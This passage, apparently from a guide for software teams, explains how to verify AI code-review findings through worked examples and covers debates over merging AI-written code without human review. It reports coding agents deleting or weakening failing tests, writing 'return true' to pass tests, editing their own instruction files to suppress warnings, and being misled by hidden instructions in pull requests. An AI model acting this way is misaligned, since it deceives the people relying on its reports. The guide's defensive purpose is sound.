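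| 4. Reproduce | Writes a test that fails if the claim is true | Mistakes in reading the code |
| 5. Judge the fix | Applies the fix, reruns all the tests and asks what else the old code did | Fixes that don't work or do new harm |

"This query may be unsafe" is too vague to test, but a reviewer can test the claim that "a visitor who types a quotation mark into the order number can change the query." If a reviewer can't turn a comment into a claim this specific, the comment is probably a suggestion about style, which they can accept or ignore.

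The third step matters because AI reviewers often lack information about the project. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 32% of respondents said that at least half the time, AI review gave incorrect feedback because it lacked unwritten project knowledge, and 28% said the same about code or documentation outside the pull request. When human reviewers find a guard, they should read its code, since a function called `clean_number` may only strip spaces.

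A test should fail for the reason given in the finding. If the finding is that customers can open each other's orders, the test should fail because one customer opened another's order, not because the test database wasn't set up.

The same test should pass once the author has applied the fix. The reviewer also needs to know what the changed line did when the code was working. Nobody established this before Debian removed a vital line from OpenSSL. The reviewer needs to read changes to the tests too. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that coding agents sometimes get tests to pass by deleting the failing ones or weakening them, for example by checking only that a result exists instead of its value.

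None of the experiments with developers tested these steps as a procedure, but reviewers report working in a similar way. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners what evidence was enough to approve a change. For AI-written changes, 55.2% chose reasoning through critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. They also gave higher priority to running the code on their own computers when AI had written it. Because these answers are about AI-written code, they only indirectly support checking an AI reviewer's comments this way.

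### Why asking the same model again is weak evidence

Asking the model "Are you sure?" is a poor substitute for these five steps. The same model will probably repeat its mistake, and many tools have already run a similar check before posting the comment.

Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of being right. If a colleague who confirms 80% of correct findings and 20% of wrong ones confirms it, that chance rises to 80%. If the model that produced the finding rechecks it instead, and that model confirms 95% of its correct findings and 85% of its wrong ones, its confirmation raises the chance only to 53%.

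With those numbers, a withdrawal would be more informative than agreement, since it would lower the chance to 25%. But a model may withdraw a correct finding because the question sounded doubtful. Shahriar and colleagues found that changing one sentence of a prompt could change many verdicts on the same code.

*The End of Code Review* argues for replacing human reviewers with agents, but concedes that agents may share blind spots when the same model family writes and reviews the code. It recommends requiring several independent agents, perhaps based on different models, to agree. This should help, but only to a limited extent, because even models from different companies tended to miss the same vulnerabilities in SecPRBench. Some of the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed had also noticed that extra agents or passes sometimes caught the same issues.

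It is better to ask the model for something the reviewer can check, such as a test that triggers the problem or the file and line where a guard is reportedly missing or present. The reviewer can run the test or read the line, and the result doesn't depend on how confident the model is.

### An injection warning about a fixed list of columns

The invented shop adds a page where customers can list their orders and choose how to sort them.

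```
SORTS = {"date": "placed_at", "total": "total_cents"}

@app.get("/orders")
@login_required
def list_orders():
    column = SORTS.get(request.args.get("sort"), "placed_at")
    query = f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = ? ORDER BY {column}"
    rows = db.execute(query, (current_user.id,)).fetchall()
    return render_template("orders.html", orders=rows)
```

The AI reviewer reports SQL injection because the visitor's `sort` value affects the query, and it suggests a placeholder. It is claiming that a visitor can put text of their choosing into the query through some value of `sort`.

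An attacker might request `/orders?sort=total; DROP TABLE orders` to try to delete the table. `SORTS.get` finds no entry with that exact name, so it returns `placed_at`. Whatever the visitor types, `column` is either `placed_at` or `total_cents`, both written by a developer, so the visitor's text never enters the query.

A test with that address would pass, but it would cover only one input. Reading the lookup covers every input, as long as no other code changes `SORTS`. The reviewer should search the project for such code. If there is none, the finding is wrong.

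The suggested fix would also stop the page from sorting orders by the column the customer chose. A placeholder supplies a value, not a column name, so the database would sort every order by the same piece of text.

The reviewer should mark the comment "Incorrect" and give the reason: "`column` can only be one of the two names in `SORTS`. Check this again if anything outside the code becomes able to add to `SORTS`." The warning could become correct if a colleague later lets staff define new sort orders on a settings page, and the team can see from the note when to reconsider it.

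### A real race condition with a fix that leaves it in place

The next change lets customers use a voucher once.

```
def redeem(code, order_id):
    voucher = db.execute(
        "SELECT used FROM vouchers WHERE code = ?", (code,)
    ).fetchone()
    if voucher is None or voucher["used"]:
        raise VoucherRejected()
    db.execute("UPDATE vouchers SET used = 1 WHERE code = ?", (code,))
    apply_discount(order_id)
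```

The AI reviewer reports a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of two operations. If two requests arrive together, both can read that the voucher is unused before either marks it as used. Both orders then get the discount. The reviewer looks for a database rule that allows only one discount per voucher and doesn't find one.

Sending two requests at once probably won't reproduce the problem. If the program takes 2 milliseconds to get from the check to the update, two requests that arrive at random moments within the same second overlap in only about 0.4% of attempts. A better test makes each request wait after the check until the other has reached the same point. In that test, both orders get the discount, so the finding is correct.

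The tool suggests a lock:

```
redeem_lock = threading.Lock()

def redeem(code, order_id):
    with redeem_lock:
        ...  # the same code as before
```

The lock lets only one request at a time run this code, but only within one running copy of the program. The shop runs four copies, each with its own lock, so two requests that go to different copies can still use the same voucher. A test that sends both requests to one copy would pass, so the reviewer needs to test across at least two copies to see that the race remains.

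The database can do the check and the update in a single command:

```
def redeem(code, order_id):
    changed = db.execute(
        "UPDATE vouchers SET used = 1 WHERE code = ? AND used = 0", (code,)
    ).rowcount
    if changed != 1:
        raise VoucherRejected()
    apply_discount(order_id)
```

Only one request can change `used` from 0 to 1. `rowcount` is the number of rows that the command changed, so the other request gets 0 and stops.

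The reviewer's own fix needs the same scrutiny as the tool's. If `apply_discount` fails after the update, the customer loses the voucher and gets no discount. The update and the discount should therefore share a transaction, which the database either completes or undoes as a whole. The reviewer accepts the finding, rejects the lock and writes down why, since GitHub's "Addressed" label would not show that the suggested fix was wrong.

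### Advice that would weaken a signature check

When a customer pays, the payment company sends the shop a message with a signature, which it calculates from the message and a secret that only it and the shop know. The shop recalculates the signature and compares the two.

```
def valid_signature(body, signature):
    expected = hmac.new(SECRET, body, hashlib.sha256).hexdigest()
    return hmac.compare_digest(expected, signature)
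```

The AI reviewer comments that `expected == signature` would be simpler and give the same result. It is claiming that the change would not affect anything the shop needs.

For any ordinary signature, both versions return the same answer, but they can take different amounts of time. `==` can stop at the first character that differs, so it may take slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. `compare_digest` takes the same time wherever the difference is, which is why programmers call it a constant-time comparison.

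The signature has 64 characters, each with 16 possible values, so guessing it all at once means choosing from 16⁶⁴ possibilities. If response times revealed exactly how many characters were right, an attacker could work them out one at a time, in at most 16 × 64 = 1,024 guesses. Real timing differences are tiny and noisy, so an attack would take far more attempts and might never succeed. But a successful attacker could make unpaid orders look paid, and the fix adds only a few characters of code.

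The reviewer should reject this advice as harmful. An ordinary test can't show the harm because it checks the answer, not the time taken. The reviewer has to know why the function exists, or look it up, before agreeing to remove it. A short code comment giving the reason would help the next person who thinks the line is clumsy.

A different comment about the same line could be correct. `compare_digest` raises an error on text containing a non-ASCII character such as "é", so a malformed signature could cause a server error. Switching to `==` would still be the wrong fix. The author should convert both signatures to bytes first so that the constant-time comparison can handle any input.

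### A clean report on a misread refund rule

The shop's terms let customers return an order within 30 days of delivery. An author uses a coding agent to write the check and describes the pull request as "Allow refunds within 30 days".

```
def can_refund(order, today):
    return (today - order.placed_on).days <= 30
```

The agent also writes two tests, which check that a customer can return an order placed 10 days ago but not one placed 40 days ago. Both pass, and the AI reviewer posts nothing.

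When there is no finding to check, the reviewer has to start from the requirement. The most useful example is one where the code and the terms might give different answers. Suppose an order placed on March 1 arrives on March 11, and the customer asks for a refund on April 5, which is 25 days after delivery but 35 days after the order.

```
def test_refund_period_starts_at_delivery():
    order = Order(placed_on=date(2026, 3, 1),
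                  delivered_on=date(2026, 3, 11))
    assert can_refund(order, today=date(2026, 4, 5))
```

The test fails because the code counts from the wrong date. The reviewer should choose "Request changes" and attach the test, which shows the problem more precisely than a comment would.

If the agent that wrote the code also wrote its tests, those tests can still catch a crash or warn about a later change. But they are very weak evidence that the code does what the shop wants, because if the agent misread the request, it based both the code and the tests on that misreading. OWASP says such tests provide no independent assurance, which is a little too strong.

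Replacing `placed_on` with `delivered_on` makes the new test pass, but the function then crashes for orders that haven't arrived yet, because they have no delivery date. The people who set the shop's terms should decide whether customers can get a refund before delivery, and neither the reviewer nor the AI should guess.

### When the checks don't settle the question

Sometimes the reviewer finds no guard and can't reproduce the problem either. Failing to reproduce a vulnerability doesn't disprove it, because the test may have used the wrong input, settings or timing. How much the failure matters depends on how likely the test was to expose a real problem. If *p* is the chance that the finding is right and *s* is the chance that the test would expose a real problem, then after the test finds nothing, the chance that the finding is right is:

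*p* × (1 − *s*) ÷ (*p* × (1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose a reviewer thought the voucher finding had a 60% chance of being right, then sent 100 pairs of requests at random moments and saw no problem. Each pair had a 0.4% chance of overlapping, so the whole test had only a 33% chance of exposing a real race, and the finding is still 50% likely to be right. A test that forced the overlap might have a 95% chance of exposing the race. If that test found nothing, the finding would be only 7% likely to be right, which is still above the 5% threshold for acting in the earlier security example.

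The reviewer should then ask whoever is likely to have the missing fact. The owner of the database code would know about a hidden guard, and the support team would know what they have promised customers. A security specialist can judge whether an attacker could reach the code. The question should name the function and the input, because "Is this safe to ignore?" is likely to get a quick yes.

The pull request's author is the obvious person to ask what the code is meant to do, but may not know. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% of respondents said that authors who couldn't explain or justify a change had become more common since AI-assisted coding, while 26% said they had become less common. If nobody can explain the disputed code, the reviewer has a good reason to hold the merge, even without proof of a bug.

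Reviewers seem to apply this more strictly to AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues found that 43.9% would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Unclear ownership was also a more common reason to pause a review of AI-written code (29.3% against 14.6%). The difference is reasonable if nobody can answer questions about the AI's code, but a doubt about leaked customer data is just as serious when a colleague wrote the code.

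The decision to hold a merge should depend mainly on whether the team could undo the harm. A leak of addresses can't be undone, and money sent to the wrong person may not come back, so an unresolved finding about either should normally stop the merge. If the worst outcome is a badly sorted page, the team can merge the change and open an issue with a named owner and a date. But if the change fixes a vulnerability that attackers are already using, the team may do better to merge it despite a less serious unresolved finding.

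### Rules for dismissing findings

A team can adopt rules so that these decisions don't depend on how well one reviewer is working that day. The four rules below are advice, and none of the studies described here measured whether they reduce wrong dismissals.

**Give a reason for every dismissal.** "False positive" isn't a reason, because it only repeats the verdict. The record should give the fact that makes the finding wrong and say what would change the answer:

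```
finding:  SQL injection in list_orders
verdict:  incorrect
because:  column can only be a name listed in SORTS
recheck:  when SORTS or list_orders changes, or on April 1, 2027
```

This record takes a minute to write, and a colleague can check it without repeating the whole investigation. A collection of such records can also show that developers are making the mistake, as with Google's warning about text formatting. OWASP's cheat sheet has no rule about dismissals. *付録 C*, a Japanese translation of an OWASP appendix on AI-assisted coding, comes closest by asking teams to track the unsafe suggestions that developers flag.

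**A second person should review a serious security finding before the team dismisses it.** If each reviewer wrongly dismisses 10% of real vulnerabilities, two people who check independently and must both agree to dismiss a finding would wrongly dismiss 1%. If the second person approves the first person's decision without checking 80% of the time, they would wrongly dismiss 8.2%. The second person should therefore read the code and the finding before reading the first person's reason for dismissing it. A second review takes too much time for style comments, so a team should reserve it for findings about access, payments or personal data.

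**Reviewers should read the code before seeing the AI comments.** Tufano and colleagues recommended this order but didn't test it. A reviewer who follows it may spend ten minutes describing a bug that the tool has already found. Letting the code's author see the AI comments first and fix the obvious problems can reduce this duplication. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, respondents ranked an AI review by the author as the most helpful AI review strategy, and 69% had used it or seen others use it. The tool could then hide the remaining comments until the reviewer has finished a first reading.

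**Suppressions should expire.** A suppression tells the tool not to report a finding again. The one for `list_orders` is correct today, but it would hide a real vulnerability if staff could add their own sort orders. It should lapse when someone changes the code it depends on. It should also lapse after a fixed period, because a guard may depend on a setting outside the repository.

Teams often write suppressions in the instruction files that AI tools read, so these files need careful review too. OWASP advises treating them as critical to security, requiring explicit approval for every change, and searching them for instructions to ignore certain files. It also says an agent shouldn't change its own instructions without a developer's approval. Otherwise, the agent could suppress a warning about code it had just written.

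### What StrongDM, OWASP and Debian say about human review

All these rules assume that a person makes the final decision, which some developers dispute. Newman and colleagues contrast StrongDM's ban on human review with guidelines from OWASP and Debian, but the original texts are less absolute about who must review what.

In the essay *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, McCarthy (2026), lists the company's ban among his rules for any team that wants to work as his does. The essay addresses the ban to teams, not agents. Willison (2026), who saw a demonstration, also describes a way of working in which no human looks at the code.

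OWASP requires a developer to review, understand and approve any AI-generated code before it is merged, and says an AI reviewer's approval can't replace human review. OWASP's cheat sheet covers AI-assisted changes and sets no rule for pull requests that people write without AI.

Debian's developers voted on AI-assisted contributions in August 2026. The winning text in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) expects contributors to "understand, review, test, and, where appropriate, modify" what an AI tool produces. It doesn't require a second reviewer, so contributors can comply by carefully checking their own AI-written code before uploading it. It encourages but doesn't require them to disclose their use of AI. The text beat a proposal with firmer expectations about disclosure by 203 votes to 148. A proposal to ban AI-written contributions failed to beat "None of the above".

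### The case for merging without human review

McCarthy's team still checks its code. The team found that ordinary tests weren't enough, because an agent could pass a narrow test by writing `return true`, or rewrite the test to suit the code. They now write "scenarios", which describe what a user wants to do from beginning to end, and often keep them where the agent can't edit them. They also built working copies of services such as Slack and Google Drive, so they can run thousands of scenarios an hour without using the real services. A model then estimates what share of the runs would satisfy the user.

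According to StrongDM, people still define the intent, scenarios and constraints before the agents start. On the refund page, a scenario in which a customer requests a refund 25 days after delivery would expose the mistake without anyone reading the code. But if the person who wrote the scenarios had misread the terms, the factory would build the wrong rule and the code would still pass the scenarios.

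*The End of Code Review* argues that AI tools produce code faster than people can read it, so a mandatory human review either delays everything or becomes a quick click on "Approve". In the second case, the code only appears to have been reviewed, which is a real weakness in any rule that counts approvals.

These arguments are strongest for routine changes that a team can specify precisely, test in a realistic copy and reverse quickly. They are weaker for security. Software that satisfies the user in 99.99% of runs is still vulnerable if the remaining one in 10,000 reveals another customer's order. McCarthy gives no figures for defects, so readers can't tell whether StrongDM's method produces safer code than human review.

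*The End of Code Review* itself keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. It largely agrees with OWASP on those changes.

### The case for requiring a person

OWASP's main reason is that an AI tool can't take responsibility for a vulnerability, so every change needs a human owner who can. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises a related objection to StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to company systems. The paper argues that removing human review upsets the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for this.

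Apart from the need for a named owner, OWASP gives two practical reasons to have a person read the code. Agents often change files unrelated to their task, and an attacker can hide instructions in a pull request to mislead an AI reviewer. A person who reads the whole diff may notice both. OWASP says the most common failure in reviewing agents' work is missing changes outside the task, though it offers no data for this.

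Debian has always held contributors responsible for what they submit. Under its resolution, those who use AI must meet the usual standards but face no special rules. This suits a volunteer project, which couldn't easily find a second reader for every upload. It also means that the contributor, who is the person most likely to overlook a mistake in the code, may be the only one who checks it.

Human review is most useful when a mistake could do lasting harm, when attackers have a reason to look for one, or when the requirements are mostly unwritten. Its usefulness also depends on the reviewer having enough time and knowledge to find problems. A tired colleague who approves 40 pull requests a day satisfies a rule that requires human approval, but adds little to the AI's review.

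A team can use different rules for different parts of its code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* proposes a series of AI checks with people making the important decisions, although nobody has tested the whole design. At the shop, a person could decide on any change that affects payments, refunds, logins or customer data, while agents merge layout changes to the help pages.

The shop could check that division by having someone carefully read a random sample of the changes that agents merged. If the reader finds no serious problems in 100 changes, the true rate of serious problems could still be as high as about 3%, since a 3% rate would produce a clean sample of that size about one time in 20. That rate might be acceptable for help pages but would be far too high for refunds.
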